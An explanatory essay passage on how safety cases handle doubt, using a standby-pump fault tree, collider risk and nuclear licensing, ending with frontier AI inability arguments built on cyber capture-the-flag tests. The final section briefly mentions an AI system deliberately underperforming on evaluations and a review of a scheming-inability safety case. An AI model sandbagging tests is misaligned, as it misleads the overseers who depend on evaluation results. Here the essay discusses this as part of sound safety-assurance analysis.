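Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, blamed rambling safety cases on a rule that admits anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system". Authors who follow that rule have no reason to stop adding material. Hawkins and colleagues proposed writing two arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. The two connect at assurance claim points, which appear as small black rectangles on the lines of a GSN diagram.

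A rectangle can go on the link from a claim to its subclaims, to a piece of context, or to an item of evidence. In the pump case, one belongs on the arrow between Goal 3 and the fault tree, where the core notation has no place to state a reason. The model adequacy argument would go there.

The author has to argue that each item of evidence is both trustworthy and appropriate. The manufacturer's record may be entirely trustworthy, with every start logged honestly, but inappropriate for pumps that stand idle. The author also has to identify the assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence, and show that any that remain are acceptable. A deficit can be acceptable because evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or because such evidence would hardly weaken the rest of the safety case. In an example about an insulin pump, one deficit is that a word processor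 might have corrupted the design document. This deficit was accepted because nobody has reported such faults and because testing the finished pump would expose a wrong document.

The doubt about idle pumps fails on both grounds, since idle machinery often rusts and a 4 per cent rise breaks the target. The engineers therefore have to reduce the deficit. Hawkins and colleagues list four ways of doing so, and each has a version for the pumps:

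- **Change the design.** If pump B is a diesel pump from another maker and β falls to 0.02, each pump can fail on up to about 3.4 demands in 1,000 before the system misses its target.
- **Change the operation.** The crew can run each pump briefly every day, although this adds wear.
- **Change the safety argument.** The engineers can add independent evidence, such as the failure records of the same pumps at other plants.
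- **Add evidence to the confidence argument.** The manufacturer can repeat the trial with idle pumps. With a hundred pumps, each standing for five weeks before every start, 2,000 starts would take nearly two years.

All four leave some doubt, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers could go on generating evidence forever. They propose stopping when the effort spent on an assurance deficit reflects its risk, which experts estimate from how likely the claim is to be false and how much a false claim would harm the safety argument. This rule is sensible, but an assurance deficit is by definition a gap in knowledge, so the experts must estimate its risk with little evidence. In a large case, it may also be impractical to write a confidence argument for every link, so somebody would have to choose which links to leave without one.

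### Justification inside each step

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), who work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, think a separate confidence argument is unnecessary. In the scheme they describe in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, each step of the argument includes a justification of why the step is valid in the given circumstances. A reader who is confident in the justification and the supporting claims is automatically confident in the conclusion.

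To keep the argument short, engineers cite established theories without arguing for them. For example, an engineer would cite the formula for failure-free trials without deriving it, but would have to justify applying it to this plant. The formula holds only if the trial resembles real use, so the justification has to deal with the five idle weeks, and readers of the main argument will see how it does so.

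They also divide a large system into modules, each with a contract that states what the module guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The pump's contract might guarantee no more than 1.5 failures in 1,000 starts, assuming that the pump never stands idle for more than a day. The plant cannot meet that assumption, and the engineers would notice this when they connected the two modules, but only if the manufacturer had written the assumption down. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave it to specialists in each field to check that the contracts are complete.

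Both approaches require a written reason for every step and differ mainly over where to put it. Putting it in the main argument makes it harder to overlook but does not end the regress, because the justification "five weeks is too short for rust to matter" is also a claim that an assessor can doubt. The engineers can either defend that claim with evidence, which extends the argument again, or stop there and leave it without further support.

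### When no new information would change the decision

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) proposes a more demanding standard, which is that a justification should be indefeasible. This means that the people who wrote it have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call this the "stopping criterion" for Assurance 2.0, their method of writing safety cases. It does not require engineers to eliminate every doubt. For example, a system built to survive two faults may one day suffer three, and the engineers may accept that risk if they have examined it, judged it small and recorded the decision.

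Under Assurance 2.0, the steps of an argument should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Anything a step needs beyond its obvious evidence becomes an extra claim beside it. For the pump data, the engineers would first claim what they had measured, that the manufacturer's pumps made 2,000 starts without a failure. To reach the claim about the plant, they would have to add that the trial resembled the plant in every way that affects starting, which the idle pumps contradict.

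A similar example in an earlier paper, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), begins with a report that a system passed a certain number of tests. Almost any system will do that eventually if nobody counts the failures, so the analyst has to claim that the successes were consecutive. An assessor could also ask the pump manufacturer whether any tests failed between the successes.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend checking whether the evidence could tell a true claim from a false one. One measure they describe is

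[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A result near 1 means that the evidence strongly favours the claim, and a result near 0 means that it is worthless. Suppose the alternative to 1.5 failures in 1,000 is that rust makes idle pumps fail on 1 start in 50. The manufacturer's pumps never stood idle, so their record is equally likely either way and the measure is 0.

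A better trial would leave 150 pumps idle for five weeks and then start each of them once. If all 150 start, the measure is about 0.89, because all of them would start 80 per cent of the time at the lower failure rate and 5 per cent of the time at the higher one. The same result would barely distinguish 1.5 failures in 1,000 from 3 in 1,000, where the measure is only 0.11. The trial could rule out severe rust but not a rise of 4 per cent.

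There may always be some condition that nobody has thought of. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) illustrates this problem with the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature. The law fails if something rigid encases the bar, or if someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no end. Some philosophers conclude that no inference of this kind is deductive. Rushby preferred to list the conditions that matter and declare, "this is where we make our stand". He admitted that this was philosophical hubris, but thought that a definite claim gave reviewers something to attack.

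### Recording the doubts

In Assurance 2.0, engineers record their doubts as defeaters. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument, might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to the philosopher John Pollock and distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater challenges a claim, for example "pumps of this type failed 6 times in 400 starts at another plant".
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for example "the manufacturer did not log starts that succeeded on the second attempt".
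- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from one to the other, for example "the manufacturer's pumps never stood idle".

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how a software tool called Clarissa handles doubts. Anyone with a doubt attaches a red oval to the relevant part of the diagram, even if the doubt is as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The tool then treats the doubted claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. It does not treat them as false, because the pumps may be reliable enough even if the manufacturer's trial fails to show it.

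Someone then investigates. If maintenance records show that idle pumps do start less reliably, the defeater is valid, and the engineers must change the plant or the argument. If the doubt is mistaken, they can defeat the defeater, for instance by showing that the rusty pumps in the records had been standing in seawater. The reply must raise a new point, since merely denying the defeater would not resolve the doubt. A defeated defeater can stay in the file so that later readers with the same doubt can find the answer.

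The engineers may also accept a doubt as a residual risk, but only if it is small. Bloomfield and Rushby grade doubts as significant, minor or negligible, and add up the minor ones, because ten minor doubts might be acceptable when a hundred would not. The doubt about idle pumps is significant for the revised tree, so the engineers cannot accept it as a residual risk.

Indefeasibility depends heavily on which doubts count as credible. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers knew that foam could hit the shuttle but had concluded in writing that it did not threaten safety, so they might well have said that no credible doubt remained. Assurance 2.0 also leaves much of the work on a model outside the argument. The safety case refers to the model and justifies using it, while specialists examine the model separately using the methods of their own field. This keeps the case readable, but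 the engineers still have to decide, in another document, where to stop arguing for the fault tree.

### Counting the doubts

Eliminative argumentation bases the whole safety case on doubt. The idea dates from 1620, when Francis Bacon proposed establishing a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) applied it to how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as the "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as engineers eliminate doubts. A team can therefore track its confidence by counting how many of the doubts it has raised are resolved.

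Suppose the team raises ten doubts about the pump data and resolves nine. The score is nine out of ten whether the remaining doubt is about idle pumps or about a misprinted serial number. If nobody thinks of the idle pumps, the score is nine out of nine. A team that misses the most important doubt therefore scores higher, and an engineer who then raises it lowers the score, although the team now knows more.

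A team could also improve its score by raising ninety trivial doubts and dismissing them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each one, so reviewers can check them.

Engineers can at least search for doubts they have missed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to argue that the system is unsafe, for which the team needs only one strong defeater. Two teams could also list their doubts separately and use the fish-counting method to estimate how many are missing, with the same caution about people who think alike. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines in two case studies whether large language models can suggest doubts that analysts have missed. These methods can lengthen the list of doubts but cannot show that it is complete.

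Eliminative argumentation has a useful way of marking where an argument ends. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), authors put an "Is OK" symbol on a step when its conclusion adds nothing to its premises. The step from "one pump or the other fails" to "at least one pump fails" would qualify. If an author put the symbol on the step from the manufacturer's pumps to the plant's, it would be an obvious mistake that a reader could point out.

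### Who makes the last judgement

Each approach ends with a judgement that nobody argues for, and a different person makes it.

| Approach | The final judgement | Who makes it | What happens to the doubt about idle pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidence argument | The remaining deficits are not worth more effort | Experts who estimate the risk of each deficit | It appears beside the safety argument, as a deficit in the data |
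| Justification inside each step | The theory is established and suits this case | Specialists in the field | The justification must answer it, or the contracts must reveal it |
| Assurance 2.0 | No credible doubt could change the decision | The developers, then the evaluators | It leaves the top claim unsupported until someone resolves it |
| Eliminative argumentation | The list of doubts is long enough | Whoever draws up the list | It lowers the score by one, or nobody notices it |

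Assurance 2.0 treats this doubt most strictly, because a single unresolved defeater leaves the whole case unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision, which makes it clear who made the last judgement and why. But Assurance 2.0 helps only once somebody raises the doubt. A contract that states how long a pump may stand idle could reveal the doubt even if nobody at the plant had thought of it. An operator could therefore use contracts to find doubts and Assurance 2.0 to deal with them.

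Developers may be too lenient when they assess their own doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews an AI company's safety case, suggests that reviewers estimate the remaining risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate. For the pumps, the assessor would estimate how often idle pumps fail before seeing the operator's figure. If the assessor estimated 5 in 1,000 and the operator claimed 1.5 in 1,000, they would have to settle the disagreement. If the assessor had seen the operator's figure first, their own estimate might have been closer to it.

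Evaluators may also have to reopen a closed case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that new threats can emerge after a system goes into use, and recommends having a quick way to investigate them, starting with the most significant. The pump operator can decide in advance what would reopen claim 3. Testing both pumps monthly makes 24 test starts a year, and if each pump fails on 1.5 starts in 1,000, the chance of any failure in the first year is about 3.5 per cent. One failed start would not disprove the claim, but it would be a good reason to look at rust again.

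## How much should doubt about the model change the risk estimate?

Even a careful argument for the pumps leaves some doubt about the model. Most of the approaches in the previous section record that doubt separately from the failure probability, so the figure a regulator compares with the target is the same whether the engineers are almost certain of their model or only fairly sure of it. Ord and colleagues worked out how the doubt should change the figure.

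### The formula

Let X be the accident, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The accident can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

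where the bar means "given". A risk assessment supplies only P(X|A), the chance of an accident if the argument is right. Its authors can allow for a mistake in one part of the argument, for instance by reaching the same point in two ways. To allow for a mistake in the whole, they would need a further argument, which could also be wrong.

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose a reader finds the report's argument solid but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

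The estimate that 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed comes partly from retraction rates. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is only a rough guide, because many flawed papers are never retracted and biomedicine may produce more errors than physics.

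One objection is that doubt could equally mean that the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that there is hardly any room below one in a billion, so almost any alternative estimate will be higher. This reply is weaker for the pump figure, which is less extreme, and engineers often make such figures pessimistic on purpose. An analyst can allow for this by counting the pump model as inadequate only if it understates the risk.

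They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

### Theory, model and calculation

It is hard to guess P(A) in one go, so Ord and colleagues split it into three parts: T, the background theory is adequate; M, the model is adequate; and C, the calculations are correct. Then

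P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The middle factor depends on the theory because a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be good. The last factor does not, because people can get the arithmetic right or wrong whatever the theory.

Their historical examples show the difference between flaws in theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated from the earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers understood the physics but had left the contribution of one material, lithium-7, out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

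For the pumps, the theory is that a standby pump is equally likely to fail each time it is needed, the model is the fault tree, and the calculation is a few multiplications. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, from which Ord and colleagues guessed that risk analysts might make a mistake in 1 simple calculation in 1,000. As an illustration, an assessor might give the theory a 0.999 probability of being sound, the model 0.992 and the calculation 0.999. The product is about 0.99, leaving a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound. About four fifths of that doubt concerns the model, so checking the multiplication again would hardly help.

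### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the earth. An analysis for an earlier machine near New York had put the yearly risk from one exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion. If each of its roughly 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

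The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied on the earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to notice if the earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out when the machine had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion a year. So experts can miss a flaw in an argument, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

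The later Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised the question of whether it could create dangerous black holes. Its 2008 safety analysis used three arguments in sequence. The first was that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that if they were stable and had no charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approved of this design because each argument still applies if the one before it fails.

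They still thought it wasn't enough. Destroying the earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, a figure they chose for illustration, then P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

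The history of collider safety arguments gives some reason for caution. Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then relied on the theory that black holes would evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004 and CERN commissioned a new analysis. The conclusion that the collider was safe stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Johnson thought this could be a sign of researchers arguing towards a fixed answer, though one would also expect it if the collider were safe for several reasons.

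Johnson, a law professor, advised judges in cases like the collider's to stop relying on tiny computed probabilities and to ask instead whether the assessors' careers depend on the experiment and how many judgement calls their reasoning requires. Johnson did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

The weakest part of the argument against the collider is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Finding a flaw in the argument doesn't show that the collider is dangerous, and nobody knows what this probability is. Ord and colleagues recognised this but put the burden of proof on those who want to run the machine, which seems reasonable when the whole planet is at stake.

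### Doubt about the pump model

The unknown term is easier to estimate for the pumps, because a mistake in a fault tree does not stop a pump from working. The tree that contains only the pumps, with 5 per cent of failures having a shared cause, gives 5.1 failures in 100,000 demands, about half of what the target allows. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that this tree is inadequate.

To estimate the failure rate in that case, suppose that nine in ten of the possible flaws are like the shut valve, which makes the plant lose cooling on about 1 demand in 4,000. The tenth is much worse, such as a fault in the controls that stops both pumps on 1 demand in 10. The average is

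0.9 × 0.00025 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01,

and nearly all of it comes from the rare, severe flaw. The formula then gives

P(X) = 0.000051 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00015,

or 1.5 failures in 10,000 demands, and the system misses its target.

The second term doesn't depend on the tree's own result, so better pumps cannot remove it. If the engineers eliminated every shared cause in the tree and its result fell to 1 in 1,000,000, the total would still be just over 1 in 10,000. Both new numbers are guesses, and the table shows how much the total depends on them. The entries are failures per 100,000 demands, and the target is 10.

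| Chance that the model is inadequate | Fails on 0.1% of demands if so | Fails on 1% if so | Fails on 10% if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.2 | 6.1 | 15.1 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 15.0 | 105 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 54.8 | 505 |

### A second argument

More of the same evidence will not remove this kind of doubt. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers a trial of about 4,600 demands without a failure, which supports, with 99 per cent confidence, a claim that the system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that the trial resembles real use, and assumes the claim is false if it does not, the total doubt roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. Doubling the length of the trial reduces the statistical doubt to 0.01 per cent, but the total stays just above 1 per cent.

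The engineers can instead look for a different kind of argument. For example, they could ignore the fault tree and collect records of whole cooling systems at 300 similar plants. With ten demands a year at each plant, about eight years without a failure would give 90 per cent confidence that such systems fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Suppose the tree misleads 1 time in 100 and the records mislead 1 time in 10. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both mislead 1 time in 1,000, and the estimate becomes

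0.000051 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000061.

That is 6.1 failures in 100,000 demands, which meets the target.

This calculation multiplies probabilities as the AND gate does, with arguments in place of pumps, and it also assumes independence. Bloomfield and Littlewood made the same comparison. Two independent arguments that each gave 90 per cent confidence would together give 99 per cent, but they thought real arguments were unlikely to be independent. They pointed out that physicists around the world had been overconfident about constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, despite checking one another's work.

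Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied how arguments about software can share mistakes. Their example combined two arguments, a test without failures and a mathematical proof that the program met its specification. The proof is no help if the specification is wrong, and testers who judge results against the same faulty specification will accept the same faulty behaviour. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third.

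If a second argument did the same for the pumps, the estimate would be about 8.4 in 100,000, which still meets the target. But the tree and the records could easily share more sources of error than that. The same engineers may decide which plants count as similar, and both arguments may use the same definition of a failed start. If the records mislead in half of the cases where the tree does, the estimate is about 10.1 in 100,000 and the system just misses the target.

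Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument can sometimes reduce confidence, even when all its evidence is favourable. For example, suppose it is equally likely that idle pumps fail on 1.5 starts in 1,000 or, because of rust, on 1 start in 20. There is also a 2 per cent chance that the recorder is broken and logs every start as a success. The engineers start 150 idle pumps and the recorder logs no failures, so they can be about 97.5 per cent confident that the pumps are good. A second trial of 150 with the same recorder also logs no failures, and their confidence falls to 97.0 per cent. Rust was already very unlikely after the first trial, so they learn little about the pumps from the second, but it makes a broken recorder more likely. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

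### The worst case

An engineer may be unwilling to guess what happens if the model is inadequate. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what can be said about the risk without that guess. The question came from the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted this. Some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the stronger figure, they could safely treat the weaker one as true.

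Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and can say nothing more. To find the worst case, put all the probability as high as this statement allows. With probability 1 − x the failure probability is exactly y, and with probability x the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the unknown term set to 1, its highest possible value. By this rule, an expert who wants to treat 1 in 1,000 as true must be 99.91 per cent confident that the real figure is below 1 in 10,000. The expert's doubt can never be larger than the final claimed figure.

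If the engineers are 99 per cent confident in the estimate of 5.1 pump failures per 100,000 demands, the worst case is about 1,005 per 100,000, a hundred times the target. They would need more than 99.995 per cent confidence in the tree to meet the target.

But the worst case describes a plant that loses its cooling every single time, and the first successful demand rules that out. Bishop and colleagues show how the bound falls as successes accumulate. Applied to the pumps, their method gives these results:

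| Demands on the whole system without a failure | Worst case, failures in 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 76 | 9.9 |
| 300 | 6.3 |

Meeting the target takes 76 demands, compared with the 46,000 needed to show it by testing alone, because the engineers started with 99 per cent confidence. A short trial cannot justify that confidence, but it can rule out the severe flaws that make the worst case so bad.

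The 76 demands have to resemble real ones, and the testers have to notice every failure. An operator could start the system 76 times in a fortnight before the plant opens, but such a short trial might not reveal rust. At the normal rate of ten demands a year, collecting the same evidence takes nearly eight years, with the plant already running. The bound also never drops below the original 5.1 in 100,000, however many demands the system handles without failing. An expert who thinks the system may have no faults at all can justify a lower bound. That might suit a simple program, but not a pump that wears out.

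### Confidence in several premises at once

The pump adequacy argument needs five claims to be true together, covering scope, structure, data, shared causes and remaining errors. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, by Bloomfield and Rushby, includes two simple ways to combine an assessor's confidence in each claim.

One way to combine the confidence in five claims is to add up the doubts. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. With 95 per cent confidence in each claim, the total doubt is at most 25 per cent, so the overall confidence that all five are true is at least 75 per cent, whether or not the claims are related. The other way is to multiply the confidences, which is correct if the claims are independent and gives 77 per cent here. If one cause, such as an out-of-date drawing, would make all five claims false together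 and nothing else could make any of them false, the overall confidence is 95 per cent.

Shared doubts weaken a second argument, because both arguments may fail together, but they strengthen a chain of premises, because it has fewer separate ways to fail.

The totals fall quickly as an argument grows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both methods to a small piece of a safety case, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It had seven components, some of them evidence and the others reasons for linking the steps. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each component needs about 99.3 per cent, because

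0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927 and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

With lower illustrative figures, such as 60, 80 and 90 per cent for the three items of evidence, multiplying gives 20 per cent overall and adding up the doubts gives zero. The whole safety case would have many more components.

This arithmetic also gives careful authors a lower figure. If the pump engineers split the scope claim in two, one for the path of the water and one for the start signal, and the assessor again has 95 per cent confidence in each, the product drops from 77 to 74 per cent, even though the plant is unchanged and the smaller claims are probably easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the assessor to adjust the figure by hand to compensate, which is sensible but makes the result depend even more on judgement. They advise caution with absolute figures and recommend the method mainly for less critical systems.

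### Implausible results

Researchers have proposed many other, more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They made small changes to the inventors' published examples and found implausible results for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could repeat, and the third's example did not suit the exercise.

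One technique rates the sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty of evidence, with the three ratings adding up to 1. Graydon and Holloway used it on an argument that a system's 21 hazards were all under control. When the evidence for hazard 20 was as good as for the first 19, the overall sufficiency was 0.80. They then rated that evidence 0.90 insufficient, meaning it strongly suggested that the hazard remained. The overall sufficiency only fell to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable.

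Next they described the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence. The figure fell to 0.08, and the argument became unacceptable. For the pumps, this would let an operator hide a bad result about the valve by listing every pipe joint as a separate hazard.

Another technique calculated 89 per cent confidence that a system was safe when the analyst had 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, the technique still gave 86 per cent confidence in safety. For the pumps, this would be like an assessor approving the tree despite being almost certain that it has missed something.

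Graydon and Holloway anticipated some replies from supporters. They agreed that a technique can fail in odd cases and still be accurate in general, but they wanted to see experiments or historical studies that showed it. Supporters might also say that assessors need some method and that a rough number is better than none. Graydon and Holloway replied that a number can be worse than a verbal judgement of the same quality, because readers may trust it more than they should.

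The supporters had little evidence. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, and a technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much. So the technique imitated the students fairly well, but nobody knew whether the students were right, and the researchers had set up and tested the technique on the same data.

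The simple rules that add doubts or multiply confidences do not hide bad evidence in this way. If an assessor has only 5 per cent confidence in one necessary claim, neither rule can give more than 5 per cent confidence overall. But they share the other fault, because their results depend on how finely the author divides the claims.

### What the numbers can support

The calculations are most useful for showing how small the doubt about a model must be for the system to meet its target. The revised pump tree, with the valve, tank and start signal, gave 9.7 failures in 100,000 demands. Suppose the system would fail on 1 per cent of demands if the model were inadequate. It then meets its target only if the chance of inadequacy is below about 0.03 per cent. If the doubts about the five claims are added together and each claim gets an equal share, the engineers need 99.994 per cent confidence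 in each, including the claim that nobody has overlooked an important cause. An assessor can reject the argument without knowing the actual level of doubt, because the kind of evidence the engineers have could not justify such high confidence.

With a diesel pump from another maker, the tree gave 5.2 in 100,000, and the tolerable doubt rises to about 0.5 per cent. That is still demanding, but a good second argument might achieve it. If the system failed on only 0.1 per cent of demands when the model was inadequate, the tolerable doubt for both designs would be roughly ten times larger. An engineer deciding where to spend money can therefore use these figures to compare designs and to see that ruling out severe flaws is worth as much as reducing the chance of a flaw.

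The figures give much weaker support for approving a plant. In the pump example, an assessor with 99 per cent confidence in the simple tree gets 15 failures in 100,000 demands and refuses approval, while another with 99.9 per cent confidence gets 6.1 and approves. People are not good at telling such levels of confidence apart, and the students' judgements suggest that the same assessor might give a different answer a month later.

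## Does the method work for systems that are poorly understood, such as frontier AI?

The pump engineers could base their argument on drawings of the pumps, the valve and the tank, and anyone who doubted the fault tree could walk through the plant. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have no such drawings. Developers train them by adjusting a huge number of values until the output improves, and no document lists what the finished system will do in each situation.

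Safety cases for these systems therefore tend to use a different sort of safety model, which represents the people who might misuse the system, the harm they might do, and the tests that should reveal whether the system could help them. The model leaves out the system's internal workings, so an engineer can't claim that it shows how the system fails. They can claim at most that if the system could cause this harm in this way, the tests would probably have shown it.

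### From attackers to test scores

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an argument of this type for cyberattacks. It is an inability argument, which means that the developer claims the system lacks the skill to do serious harm even without safeguards. They thought that developers were already relying largely on this reasoning, often without writing it down. The argument has four steps:

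1. The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. Since nobody can test this on a real power grid, the developer picks exercises to stand in for the attack. In these "capture the flag" challenges, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
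3. The developer finds out how well people at different levels of skill do on the exercises with only an internet search to help them. The system fails the safety test if it lifts a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher.
4. Testers run the exercises. If the scores stay below the mark, the developer concludes that the system can't give the non-expert that much help.

A developer can't list scenarios for kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet, so Goemans and colleagues recommend watching for new attacks after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and keeping a plan for taking the system offline quickly.

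The table gives the main assumption at each link, with the evidence and the doubts that Goemans and colleagues suggest.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence that could justify it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to scenarios | The list includes the easiest ways to do serious harm | Studies by outside experts | Governments may keep attack methods secret |
| Scenarios to exercises | A system that fails the exercises can't help with the real attack | Expert judgement, and a comparison with the steps of a real attack | Developers have commercial reasons to pick exercises the system fails |
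| Exercises to pass mark | The mark separates non-experts from apprentices | Experiments with people at both levels | Volunteers lack an attacker's motives |
| Scores to inability | Testers drew out everything the system can do | Records of many attempts with different prompts, tools and extra training | Attackers may have better techniques or data |
| Release to new attacks | The developer would notice and react in time | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a product is costly |

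Goemans and colleagues marked three further claims as assumptions without evidence. One, that every attack is of either a known or a new kind, is harmless because it is trivially true. The other two matter more. One is that the choice of exercises and the pass mark are the only things about the exercises that need checking. The other is that testers can underestimate a system only by not trying hard enough or because the system deliberately does badly. These two claims resemble the scope claim for the pumps, but there is no plant to walk through to check them. Goemans and colleagues called this type of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

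The assumption about the easiest scenarios is also questionable. Goemans and colleagues reasoned that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. That is reasonable for people, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones, but an AI system might do well on a difficult task that resembles its training data and badly on a simple one that doesn't. The scenarios also measure only skill, so a system will pass if it lets a criminal attack a hundred targets instead of one without making the criminal more skilled. The paper lists this as a problem for further research.

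It is also hard to say how accurate the safety model must be. In the pump case, the target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands determined the maximum share of common-cause failures. Goemans and colleagues deliberately put no number on "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. This is honest, but an assessor then cannot calculate how many missed scenarios would be too many.

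### What a low score is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails all 40 exercises in a test. The formula for failure-free trials, with success and failure swapped, gives 95 per cent confidence that the system succeeds on less than about 7 per cent of exercises like these. A system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all 40 about 13 times in 100. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts with that system would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. To rule out this risk, testers need many more exercises, or many attempts at each.

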